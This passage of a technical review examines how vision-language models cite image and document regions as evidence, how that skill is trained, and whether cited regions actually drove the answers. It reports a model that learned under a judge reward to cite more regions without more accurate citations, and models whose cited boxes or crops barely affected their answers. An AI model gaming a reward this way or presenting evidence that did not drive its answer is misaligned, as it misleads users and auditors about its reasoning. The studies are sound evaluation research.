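1. A layout parser divides every page into layout elements and records the page and box of each. Half of the documents had more than 388 elements.
2. A retriever, which turns text and pictures into comparable vectors, computes a vector for a cropped picture of each element.
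3. The vision-language model reads the pages and writes an answer with a list of quotes. Each quote is a sentence, a table row or cell, a caption or a note.
4. The retriever computes a vector for each quote and its cosine similarity to every element in the document. It ignores any page number the model gives, because those are unreliable.
5. An algorithm assigns each quote to one element, never using an element twice, so that the similarities add up to the highest possible total.
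6. The boxes of the assigned elements become the cited regions.

The fifth step can assign a quote to its second-best match. Suppose it has to match two quotes to a table and a paragraph, one quote to each. The first quote has a similarity of 0.80 to the table and 0.70 to the paragraph, and the second has 0.75 and 0.40, so both fit the table best. Matching the first quote to the table gives a total of 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20, while matching the second to the table gives 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45. The second total is higher, so the first quote is assigned to the paragraph. This is correct if the first quote came from the paragraph, but if both quotes are rows of the same table, one of them is still assigned elsewhere.

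### The same models with both formats

Liu and colleagues' partial re-run of CiteVQA was one half of this comparison. They kept only questions whose evidence they could verify in the original PDFs. The six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, answered all 719 questions twice, once with coordinates and once with quotes. The pages, questions and scoring stayed the same.

Recall of the key elements was at most 8.1 percent with coordinates and between 25.9 and 46.9 percent with quotes. The attribution hallucination rate fell from 82–97 percent with coordinates to 39–65 percent with quotes. Answer ratings changed by at most 2.3 points for five of the six models, but Qwen3-VL-8B's rating fell by 6.2 points, mainly on questions that need a calculation. Only the coordinate prompt contains a worked example that leads this model to write out its arithmetic.

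Using quotes instead of coordinates helped Qwen3.5-27B most in finding the right element once it had the right page. With coordinates, it cited the right page for 45.5 percent of the key elements but matched only 7.8 percent of the elements. With quotes, the figures were 56.1 and 44.5 percent. So on the right page, it matched the right element about 17 percent of the time with coordinates and 79 percent with quotes. Some of this gain is automatic, because the matcher returns only whole elements, so a correct match nearly always has a good outline.

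When Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gave no readable box in response to the coordinate prompt, it usually answered the question and then, without being asked, described where the evidence was using page numbers, section titles and table names. Compliance was also a problem with the quote format. Qwen3.5-9B gave usable quotes in just 49 percent of its responses, and its recall was the lowest of the six models.

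### What the controls rule out

The quote system adds a parser, a retriever and a matching step, which might find the evidence with little help from the model. Liu and colleagues ran three controls to check this. The table shows recall in percent over all 719 questions. (The figures above leave out responses that the judge failed to score, so they differ slightly.)

| Model | Coordinates | Boxes snapped to elements | Search with question | Search with question and answer | Quotes |
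|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

Badly drawn boxes are a minor part of the problem. Snapping, which replaces each of the model's boxes with the element it overlaps most on the stated page, raised recall to only 23.5 percent at best. It would have fixed most of the failures if the models had pointed to the right elements but drawn the boxes badly.

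In the next control, the retriever searched with only the question and returned as many elements as the model had cited with quotes. The quotes scored 13 to 19 points higher than this search for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, so the retriever alone can't explain the quotes' performance.

But the retriever accounts for more of the improvement than the main comparison suggests. For every model, a search using only the question found more evidence than the model's own boxes did, even after snapping. For Gemma-3-12B, the model's quotes added less than one point over searching with the question alone, so there is hardly any sign that this model knew where the evidence was.

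Adding the model's own answer to the search closed most of the gap, and for three models it gave better results than quotes did. Liu and colleagues treat this as a second way to read the same output, because the model's words contain location information that its coordinates don't convey.

The control shows that software can find the evidence from what the model wrote, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model knew where the evidence was. An answer of "$4.2 million" resembles the table row with that figure whether the model read the row or guessed. Quotes are better evidence that the model knew the location, because it can hardly copy an obscure sentence it hasn't found. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, recall was 52.1 percent with its quotes, 45.0 percent with the question and answer, and 28.3 percent with the question alone.

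Searching with the quotes also finds different evidence from searching with the question and answer. Always picking the better of these two results for each question would give an average recall of 51.9 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for the question and answer alone. Picking the better of the question-and-answer search and a search on the question alone would add only 2.4 points to that 40.8. In a real system, the better result would not be known, but the system could show both, which would give users more regions to look at.

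### How far the format explains the failure

Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure with coordinates is "largely an artifact of the output format". But the format can't be an obstacle in itself, because some commercial models do well with it. On CiteVQA's full set of single-document questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro boxed 68.9 percent of the key elements, far more than any of the six open models reached with quotes. The question sets differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues accept this and call the skill "merely unlearned", meaning that the open models have had too little practice at boxing evidence.

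Other experiments also find a gap between the information in a model and what it writes. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models that gave wrong coordinates for points in charts. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. The probes recovered every position correctly from the vision encoder but did worse on the layers of the language model, so the positions apparently became harder to read after the encoder passed them on.

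Models can also misunderstand coordinate units. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of nine parts of a photograph contained an object. The models always answered with an option number, and only the descriptions of the options changed. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 68.5 percent of the time when the options were phrases such as "bottom-right", 59.5 percent when they were coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999, and 20.0 percent when they were pixel coordinates.

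The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well with phrases, but it scored 59 percent with pixels and 5 percent with the 0–999 scale, which is below the 11 percent expected from guessing. It seems to have treated those numbers as pixel coordinates. Each model did better with the units it was trained on. Gemini also lost 11 points with pixel coordinates, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

But this can't be the main reason for the CiteVQA results, because CiteVQA uses the scale that Qwen3-VL learned, and Qwen3-VL-8B still boxed almost none of the key elements. Frontera Del Valle also tested only a choice among nine options and warns against applying the result to models that write their own boxes.

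A test by De Grandis and colleagues comes closer to separating finding the evidence from writing its location. On the single pages of DocAttriBench, Qwen3-VL-8B had an average box F1 of 14.9 percent when it had to answer and draw a box. It scored 21.1 percent when it only had to draw the box, and 29.1 percent when it was also given the correct answer. So having to answer as well lowered the score, and so did not knowing the answer. But a model that can read a page ought to find a statement on it when told what the statement says, so the low score even then suggests that the model has trouble writing the location.

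Using quotes still leaves many failures that have nothing to do with coordinates. Liu and colleagues traced what happened to each key element when Qwen3-VL-8B used quotes, and found that it recovered about 35 percent of them. For another 14 percent, the parser had produced no element that matched the label closely enough, usually because its element was larger. For 16 percent, the right element was among the retriever's top five candidates for some quote but wasn't selected in the matching. The remaining 35 percent or so were never among those candidates, mostly because the model hadn't quoted that evidence at all, and changing the output format would not fix these failures.

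The open models' failure is partly one of knowledge and partly one of output format. They often have enough information to identify the evidence but can't give its location as a box, and they also overlook much of the evidence a reader would need.

### Teaching models to write boxes

If models mainly lack practice, training on labeled pages should help a lot. It did for VISA, a system by Ma and colleagues that draws boxes around evidence in screenshots. They made about 87,000 training examples from Wikipedia and 100,000 from medical papers. For Wikipedia, people had already marked the passage that answered each question, so they only had to render the page and read the passage's position from the page's code. For the medical papers, they took elements with known positions and had a model write a question about each. They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B to write the answer and the coordinates as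 ordinary text.

Without this training, the ten times larger Qwen2-VL-72B drew a correct box (IoU of at least 0.5) for only 1.5 percent of the questions in each set. When given only the relevant document, the trained model drew a correct box for 54.2 percent of the questions on Wikipedia and 68.2 percent on the papers. Its answer accuracy on Wikipedia was 65.2 percent, slightly below the 67.6 percent of a version trained without boxes.

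But the skill transferred poorly to other kinds of pages. A model trained only on the papers drew correct boxes for 0.2 percent of the Wikipedia questions. A model trained only on the Wikipedia pages did so for 27.8 percent of the questions about papers, but this fell to 1.7 percent when Ma and colleagues stopped cropping the training pages at random. The models had apparently learned to place boxes in ways that suited pages of a certain size and layout. A developer who tests a model only on the kind of page it was trained on would miss this weakness.

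Once a model has learned to write boxes, its main problem is finding the right evidence to box. Of 50 remaining errors that Ma and colleagues inspected on Wikipedia, 43 were boxes in the wrong section, 4 were slightly misplaced, and 3 were around a larger or smaller unit than the labeled one.

Two later systems attach boxes to the steps of the model's reasoning. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Look as You Think*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out how it reaches an answer and to box the evidence for each step, moving from a broad part of the page to a specific element. The model first learned from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and people had checked. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training reinforces those that earn more reward. This stage used 5 percent of the VISA data and four rewards:

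- The answer reward is for matching the correct answer.
- The grounding reward is for a final box that matches the labeled one.
- The step reward is for boxed regions that resemble the text of their steps. It counts only if the answer is good enough, and part of it depends on the boxes not overlapping much, since the model could otherwise repeat one box at every step.
- The format reward is for following the required layout.

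The share of correct final boxes rose from 2.2 to 53.7 percent on single Wikipedia pages and from 3.8 to 49.9 percent on papers. The paper lists VISA at 28.3 percent on Wikipedia, but VISA's own paper reported 54.2 percent, so it is safer to call the two about equal there. VISA did better on papers, but the new model needed far fewer labeled examples.

The step reward improved the final box only slightly. Without it, the Wikipedia score fell only to 49.8 percent, whereas removing the answer and grounding rewards reduced it to 30.4 percent. The boxes on the steps may still help a reader follow the reasoning, but a region that resembles what a step describes isn't necessarily what led the model to that step.

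*Chain of Evidence* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that need several documents. For example, finding out which university the director of *Inception* attended requires one page that names the director and another about his life. The model receives five screenshots and, for each step, names a screenshot, boxes the evidence and writes down what it was looking for.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct evidence |
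|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78.6% | 7.4% |

On Wikipedia pages, training on 35,210 questions let a small model point to the evidence much better than two large ones that answered almost as well. The scoring was more lenient than in CiteVQA, since a box on the right screenshot passed if its IoU with the labeled region was at least 0.3 or its center lay inside that region. The five screenshots also always included the ones with the evidence.

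The trained model did much worse on questions whose answers aren't stated outright on any page. It chose the right pages for 99.5 percent of these questions, but it boxed the right evidence for only 38.4 percent and answered 30.5 percent correctly. Training a model to write boxes doesn't help much if it can't work out which facts the answer follows from.

### Training without labeled regions

Labeling regions in long documents is expensive, so the Aalto team looked for a way to train without them. They used the quote system with Qwen3-VL-8B. For each training question, the model wrote eight responses, and the system turned the quotes into regions. A judge model then compared the answer with the correct one and looked at cropped pictures of the regions. It gave three scores from 0 to 5: one for the answer, one for the relevance of the evidence, and one for coverage, meaning how much of the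 needed information the regions contain together. The reward is

reward = (answer / 5) × (relevance + coverage) / 10

A response that scores 4 for the answer, 3 for relevance and 2 for coverage gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the two parts are multiplied, the reward is 0 if the answer scores 0 or the evidence is useless, even if the other part is good. Training then makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average of its group of eight, so a response with a reward of 0.4 becomes more likely if the average is 0.3.

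After training on 1,584 questions, recall rose from 39.9 to 51.3 percent and strict attributed accuracy rose from 22.4 to 33.8 percent. The attribution hallucination rate fell from 41.2 to 28.4 percent. But precision, roughly the share of cited regions that match labeled evidence, fell from 37.6 to 26.5 percent because the model cited 4.6 regions per response instead of 2.1.

When Liu and colleagues at Aalto cut the trained model's list to the number of regions the original model had cited for the same question, the gain disappeared and recall was about 31 percent, lower than before training. The model had learned to cite more regions, but its individual citations had not become more accurate.

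The reward encourages the model to return extra regions. Under its instructions, the judge gives full marks for relevance if one picture clearly contains the fact, and more pictures can only improve coverage, so extra regions do little to lower the reward. Estimating roughly from the averages, a reader gets 0.4 more regions that match the labels and 2 more that don't.

Some of those extra regions are still useful. On the questions where the trained model cited more regions than before, a separate judge rated the relevance of its evidence at 60.1 out of 100, up from 52.3, so the labels evidently leave out some content that supports the answers. Someone checking a contract may be willing to read two additional paragraphs to avoid missing the clause that matters, but they are a nuisance when the question is simple and has one source.

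### When a quote matches nothing

The quote system returns an element for every quote, even one the model made up. Suppose a model invents the sentence "The penalty for late payment is 2 percent." The most similar element may be a real paragraph about late payment that gives a different figure or none. The user then sees a neat box around a paragraph on the right topic. A box drawn from bad coordinates may look wrong, for example by cutting through lines or covering empty space, but the quote system's box always fits its element, so its shape doesn't reveal the error.

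Depending on the model, only 15 to 40 percent of the quotes exactly matched text in a single element. Many of the others are not invented, since a quote may span two elements or the parser may have misread the text, but the matcher handles these the same way as invented quotes.

The system could withhold regions whose similarity to the quote is low. Liu and colleagues found that similarity partly predicts whether a region is correct. About 10 percent of citations in the lowest fifth by similarity matched a key element, compared with 16 to 47 percent in the highest fifth, depending on the model. For Qwen3.5-27B, keeping only the top fifth raised the share of correct regions from 30.6 to 43.6 percent, but more than half of the remaining regions were still wrong, and most of the correct ones were discarded. Showing the quote next to the region would help more in the invented example, because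 the reader could see that the region doesn't contain the sentence.

Quotes also fail when the evidence has no words, because the model has nothing to copy. The system can reach a figure through its caption or notes, but even with captions included, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered only 9.9 percent of the key figures, compared with 38.1 percent of the text and 35.4 percent of the tables. In one case, when asked about the colors and shapes of the markers in a chart, the model wrote a description of the chart as its "quote", and the matcher returned a heading on the previous page.

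Coordinates don't have this limitation, since a box can go around anything, including a dent in a car door or a shadow on a scan. For documents, Liu and colleagues suggest a third option, in which the model names one of the parser's elements directly. That would let the model cite a chart that has no caption and prevent it from inventing a quote, though it could still name the wrong element.

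## Does the marked region show what drove the answer?

Researchers test whether an answer depended on a marked region by editing, hiding or swapping the region and asking the question again. In the experiments so far, answers depended on the region much less often than users would assume from the marking, partly because the same evidence often appears in more than one place.

### X-rays with a known cause

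It is hard to test a method for finding the cause of an answer, because usually nobody knows the true cause. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, got around this by editing chest X-rays. They took three public datasets on which experts had boxed abnormal findings, and turned each finding into a question such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" (Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.) They put the resulting 6,170 questions to six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. A question counted for a model only if it passed three steps:

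1. The model answers correctly.
2. RadEdit, a model that edits X-rays, repaints the boxed area without the finding, and the tested model changes its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, in two versions, and the tested model keeps its answer both times.

In the cases that pass, the expert's box is both supporting and causal evidence. The models produced 1,880 such cases when they answered directly and 2,060 when they first reasoned step by step, which is 5 to 6 percent of all answers and about 10 percent of the correct ones.

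In the other 90 percent, the models may still have used the evidence. RadEdit may have left traces of the finding, or repainting the rest of the image may have disturbed an answer that depended on the box. But every question is about a finding that is present, so "yes" is always correct. Some models probably answered "yes" without relying on the evidence. With reasoning, Gemma3-4B answered 92 percent of the questions from the ImaGenome dataset correctly, but only 5 percent passed all three steps. MedGemma-4B, a related model with medical training, looks far worse at reading X-rays on accuracy alone, with 52 percent correct, but 18 percent passed all three steps.

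### Eleven methods and MedFocus

Xiong and colleagues then tested whether 11 existing methods could find the expert's box from the original X-ray. Most use attention, gradients or masking, and two prompt the model to locate its evidence. The table shows the average intersection over union (IoU), in percent, for some of these methods and for MedFocus, the team's own method, when the models answered directly.

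| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (hiding small patches) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Model writes coordinates | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Model names the region, software outlines it | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

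Gradient-weighted attention was the best existing method on two of the datasets, probably because it marked almost the entire X-ray. Its boxes covered at least 99.9 percent of the experts' boxes on every dataset. A method that marks the whole image gets an IoU equal to the share of the image that the experts' boxes fill, so a method may be able to score 39 on ImaGenome without locating the relevant region.

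Gradient-weighted attention averages about 26 across the datasets when each dataset is weighted by its number of cases. Xiong and colleagues also tuned the cutoffs of three other methods on separate questions, which raised their averages from 13–20 to 25–26. With the tuned cutoffs, the three methods still did no better than a method that marks nearly everything.

The boxes the models wrote as coordinates had the lowest scores in the table. This is probably partly because models have trouble writing locations as numbers, a problem that also appears in CiteVQA, since scores were much higher when the models named the region in words. But those higher scores are again close to what marking everything would get.

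MedFocus hides whole parts of the chest instead of small patches:

1. It outlines 11 parts, such as the heart and each lung, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known anatomy. The matching allows for disease that adds or removes dense tissue. A second model, MedSAM, cleans up the outlines.
2. It blacks out the box around each part in turn, and around four left-right pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes.
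3. It marks the part or pair with the largest effect, or the whole image if no effect is large enough.

The effect is like the MAPPET score for document pages, but it adds up the falls in log-probability over the answer's tokens instead of averaging them, and it ignores any rises:

effect = sum of max(0, log p with the part shown − log p with the part hidden)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90. Hiding the left lung lowers this to 0.30, and hiding the heart lowers it to 0.85. The effect is log(0.90 / 0.30) = 1.10 for the lung and log(0.90 / 0.85) = 0.06 for the heart, so MedFocus marks the left lung. It would mark the whole image if the probability stayed at or above 0.675, which is 75 percent of its original value, whichever part was hidden.

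MedFocus reached an average IoU of 37.9, about 12 points higher than the tuned methods. Xiong and colleagues also checked that the regions it chose mattered more to the answer than others of the same size. On a subset of cases, the original answer had an average probability of 0.22 with the chosen region hidden and 0.57 with an equal area hidden elsewhere.

The size of the gain depends on the dataset. MedFocus beat the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome, which records its findings by the same anatomical parts that MedFocus chooses from. The lead was 10 points on PadChest-GR and only 1 on VinDR-CXR, where the findings are small. MedFocus can mark a lung but not a nodule inside it, so a doctor would still have to search the lung for the nodule. This is also why only 16 percent of the area it marked on VinDR-CXR was inside the experts' boxes.

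Many of the existing methods got worse when the models reasoned step by step. The IoU of Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5 to 23.7 on ImaGenome, while that of MedFocus only fell from 54.3 to 53.0. MedFocus also had to fall back on the whole image much less often. Xiong and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently. But MedFocus sums the effect of hiding a region over all the output tokens, so the effect grows with the length of the output. If hiding a lung made each of 100 tokens just 1 percent less probable, the probability of the whole output would fall to 37 percent of its original value, and MedFocus would mark the lung.

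### What the selection leaves out

The three steps give a trustworthy answer key, but they remove the cases in which users and auditors most need help. They exclude wrong answers, as well as correct answers that depended on something outside the expert's box, such as a hospital's label in the corner. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether any method can expose a bad reason for a correct answer.

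Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may also exclude evidence that the boxes don't capture, such as the width of the heart compared with the chest. On ImaGenome, the selection favored findings that cover a large area. Questions about findings with more than two annotated parts made up 28 percent of the original questions and 45 percent of the selected ones. Because each model has its own selection, the two MedGemma models supplied 55 percent of the direct-answer cases, which gives them more weight in the averages.

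### The right region beside a wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) mainly study wrong answers. They used questions about pictures and documents in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. For each layer of a model, they compared the average attention to image patches inside and outside those boxes. The early layers attended mostly to the text. The deeper layers concentrated on the boxed evidence, and on average they did so even when the answer was wrong.

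In one example, the model attended to the right spot but mentioned a "nano receiver", probably because that phrase often appears with the brand name Logitech in training text. In another, it attended to the evidence and then declined to answer. The averages don't show how many wrong answers the model gave while attending to the right region.

The team also used about 100 examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the evidence. They then darkened the parts of each image that these layers attended to least and asked the same questions again. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, so the undarkened regions often held information that the models had failed to use.

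For four of the models, including the one that gained most (11.1 points), the attention came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their gains show that the regions were useful, but not that these models had found the evidence themselves. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. For all the models, the new prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, which could explain part of the gain on questions about text.

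As with the misread receipt, the marked region in these cases gives users no reason to believe the answer, but reading it can reveal the error. Most of these questions were about printed text, so users could read the region and check. If the model had declined to answer, they could read the answer themselves.

### Hiding the region that the model names

Many systems ask the model itself to name the region, in words or as coordinates. A test for dependence then needs no annotations:

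1. Ask the question and record the answer and the region.
2. Hide that region and ask again.
3. Hide an area of the same size elsewhere and ask again.
4. Over many questions, compare how often each change makes a correct answer wrong.

The third step is necessary because a black box placed anywhere in the picture can disturb a model. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) ran this test in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that they had trained to answer questions about videos. The models write out their reasoning and give a time span and a bounding box for each reasoning step. Of the two datasets, CLEVRER has computer-generated videos of colliding objects, and NExT-QA has real videos. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

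| What the researchers hid | Hidden as named | Same size elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, the named boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA, the named boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA, the named objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On CLEVRER, the named boxes mattered about twice as much to the answer as other areas. On NExT-QA they hardly mattered, even though their locations were good by the usual standard. About 61 percent matched the box that an object detector drew around the named object, compared with 18 percent of randomly placed boxes. A benchmark that checks only location would not show this difference between the datasets.

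The number for NExT-QA may be low because the models didn't use the boxes, or because they used them and then found the same object in another frame. A reasoning step cites only about two of the 16 frames, while the named objects were visible in 14 on average. More answers changed when the researchers hid an object in every frame. After the original boxes disappeared, the models usually boxed another spot in the same frame, which also fits the second explanation.

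Even on CLEVRER, models that answer without naming any boxes depend on the same evidence to a similar degree, so the test doesn't show that writing down the box helped the model reach its answer.

Documents have the same problem with repeated evidence. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *One Fact, Many Places* that about one in five questions in *MMLongBench-Doc*, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs, has a second copy of a needed fact outside the labeled evidence. For each model, they took questions of this kind that it had answered correctly and hid the labeled evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94 percent correctly, but only 53 percent when they hid every copy they had found. The three smaller models fell from 76–86 percent to 20–31 percent. These drops are large, although each model was tested on only 25 to 32 such questions.

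Yuan and colleagues point out that even hiding every copy can't show which one the model used. This doesn't matter to someone checking a single answer, since they can check it against any copy.

### Swapping the crop

Some models zoom in while they reason, by writing the coordinates of a region and receiving an enlarged crop of it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced these crops with crops from the wrong place. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large pictures, this lowered the accuracy of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by only 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Putting a mistake into the written reasoning instead lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

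This comparison may understate the importance of the crops. The mistake in the text stated a wrong answer, while a wrong crop only lacked the evidence. The model also still had the full picture and the reasoning it had written with the original crop, and that reasoning may already have contained the answer.

Many of the original crops were also poor evidence. Based on GPT-4o ratings, they supported the answer in 50 percent of cases for DeepEyes and 26 percent for Pixel-Reasoner, so the researchers often replaced one unhelpful crop with another.

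Liu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for choosing small crops that were enough for another model to answer the question. After this training, 61 percent of the crops supported the answer, but swapping them still lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. The training made the crops much more useful to a reader, though the answers seem to depend on them only a little more than before.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) proposes a more direct reward, which favors answers whose probability falls more when researchers alter the evidence region than when they alter other regions of the same size.

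### Answers without any image

If a model gives the same answer without the image, it didn't need any region of the image to reach that answer. The output alone doesn't show where an answer came from, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers given with and without the image to label those that probably came from the text.

Such answers are common on benchmarks. In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, every frontier model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark without the images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46 percent of the questions. (A single model would manage fewer.)

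This comparison can't show whether the model used the image when it had one. A model might guess "72" for an unseen thermostat and still read the display when it can see it. The comparison also can't show which region mattered, as *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) notes. That paper instead changes the image to suit the claim being tested. For example, it mirrors the picture to test whether a model used the image to decide that a cup is left of a plate. Mirroring makes the claim false, so a model that used the image should give it a lower probability. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) also matches the change to the question for medical images, removing the whole image, a lesion or a surgical instrument.

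### Who is misled

Whether a marked region misleads someone depends on what they want to know. In the thermostat example, a model outputs "72" and marks a region, and that region can be evidence in three ways.

| The region is | Example | User checking this answer | Auditor judging the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and supporting | The display, which the model read | Can confirm or reject the answer | Learns what the model used |
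| Supporting only | The display, boxed after a guess | Can confirm or reject the answer | May wrongly conclude that the model can read displays |
| Causal only | A sticker with "72" on it | Can't check the answer, but may accept it anyway | Learns that the model used a bad cue |

A marked region that supports the answer but did not drive it misleads the auditor. If Gemma3-4B had drawn a sensible box with each "yes", its 92 percent accuracy would have looked like skill at reading X-rays.

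Marking a region that drove the answer but doesn't support it can mislead users, especially those who can't tell that it is irrelevant. If the system marks a sticker on the wall, the user can easily see that something is wrong, but a patient might accept an irrelevant patch of an X-ray as evidence for a diagnosis. Auditors want to see these regions, though, and a system that always marks the most convincing evidence would hide them.

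The test that helps an auditor can therefore be a poor filter for users. Yuan and colleagues describe EVICT, a system that hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the model still gives the same one. Its developers advise against using it for questions about charts, where most of the unchanged answers were correct. A user could have confirmed many of those answers by looking at the chart.

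## Do people judge answers better when shown a region?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence is thin. In the experiment closest to real use, highlighted evidence helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, highlights made people miss more errors. Older experiments with heatmaps found little or no benefit, but they tested a different task, in which people had to guess whether a model would be right before they saw its answer.

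### Guessing whether a model will be right

The heatmap experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used models far weaker than today's. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a model that chose from 1,000 fixed answers and often based its choice on the first few words of the question. Asked "Is it raining?", it often answered "no" whatever the picture showed.

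The team recruited 280 crowdworkers, who gave 28,000 responses. Each worker got one question, such as "What room is this?", paired with 100 pictures. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 pictures, some learned after each prediction how the model had answered. Some also saw an attention map, a Grad-CAM heatmap or a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers.

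Without feedback, workers correctly predicted success or failure 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for always predicting success. Feedback on the first 50 pictures raised their accuracy on the last 50 by 13 percentage points, and it raised accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21 to 51 percent. Neither the heatmaps nor the confidence chart made a significant difference, with or without feedback.

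Workers who got feedback had apparently learned the model's habits. For example, the model answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time, a habit that no heatmap shows. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) did find a benefit from showing explanations. Its 90 participants, split into six groups of 15, made 10,513 predictions. The control group saw only the picture and the question. The other groups also saw explanations, such as an attention map, outlines of the objects the model attended to, or boxes with a written explanation. After each prediction, everyone saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

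People who saw explanations predicted more accurately, but the gain was significant only on questions that the model got wrong. On those questions, explanations that people rated as more helpful were associated with worse predictions. The group that could redraw the attention map and see how the model's answer changed was more confident but less accurate than the other groups that saw explanations.

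These results are less certain than they appear, because the statistical test treated all 10,513 predictions as independent although each group had only 15 people. The control group also had much more practice, with 4,124 predictions compared with 846 for the group that saw every kind of explanation. This difference would tend to hide any benefit from explanations.

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) investigated why attention maps help so little. People in their experiment correctly predicted the model's success or failure 57.18 percent of the time without a map and 56.87 percent with one, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

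The researchers then compared the maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Participants tended to predict that the model would be right when the map highlighted a relevant part of the picture, but the maps highlighted relevant parts about as much when the model was wrong.

To warn people of failures, the team added a second kind of heatmap, called an error map. They trained another network to predict when the model would fail, then highlighted the parts of the picture that contributed most to a prediction of failure. The table shows the percentage of people's predictions that were correct.

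| What people saw with the picture and question | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 57.2 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Standard attention map | 56.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Attention map that best separated right from wrong answers, and error map | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| Map trained to match human attention, and error map | 60.1 | 65.2 | 55.1 |

The error maps raised people's accuracy at predicting whether the model would be right by about 3 points. With the maps in the third row, people anticipated many more failures but also doubted more of the successes, so part of the effect came from trusting the model less overall. With the maps in the fourth row, people did slightly better on both failures and successes. But the network that produced the error maps could predict whether the model would be right with about 70 percent accuracy, so people would have done better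 if they had seen its prediction instead of its map.

### Why predicting isn't verifying

These three experiments tested whether seeing a region helps people predict the model's mistakes, not whether it helps them check a particular answer. The same region can help with one task and hinder the other.

In one example from Ray and colleagues, an attention map misleads someone predicting whether the model will be right, but helps someone who can already see the answer catch the error. The model is asked what kind of truck is in the picture, and the map highlights the truck. Someone who hasn't seen the answer expects it to be right because the model is attending to the correct object. The model answers "pickup", but the vehicle is a dump truck. A reader who sees that answer can look at the highlighted truck and tell that it isn't a pickup.

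So the poor results for heatmaps are weak evidence against region citations. They don't support region citations either, because most people can find a truck in a photograph without help.

They matter more for readers who can't interpret the region, such as patients shown a box on a chest X-ray, who can only judge whether the box seems to be in a sensible place. People in these experiments did something close to that, and they learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right. The same check may not help much with newer models either, because *Seeing but Not Believing* found that recent models also attended to the right evidence, on average, when their answers were wrong.

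### Highlights that hid errors

Some newer experiments do show people the answer. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights on text. Its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, prompts a language model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write out its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colors, so a reader can see which part of the question each highlighted part of the answer refers to.

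Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only highlighted answers, and the rest saw the same answers with the highlights removed.

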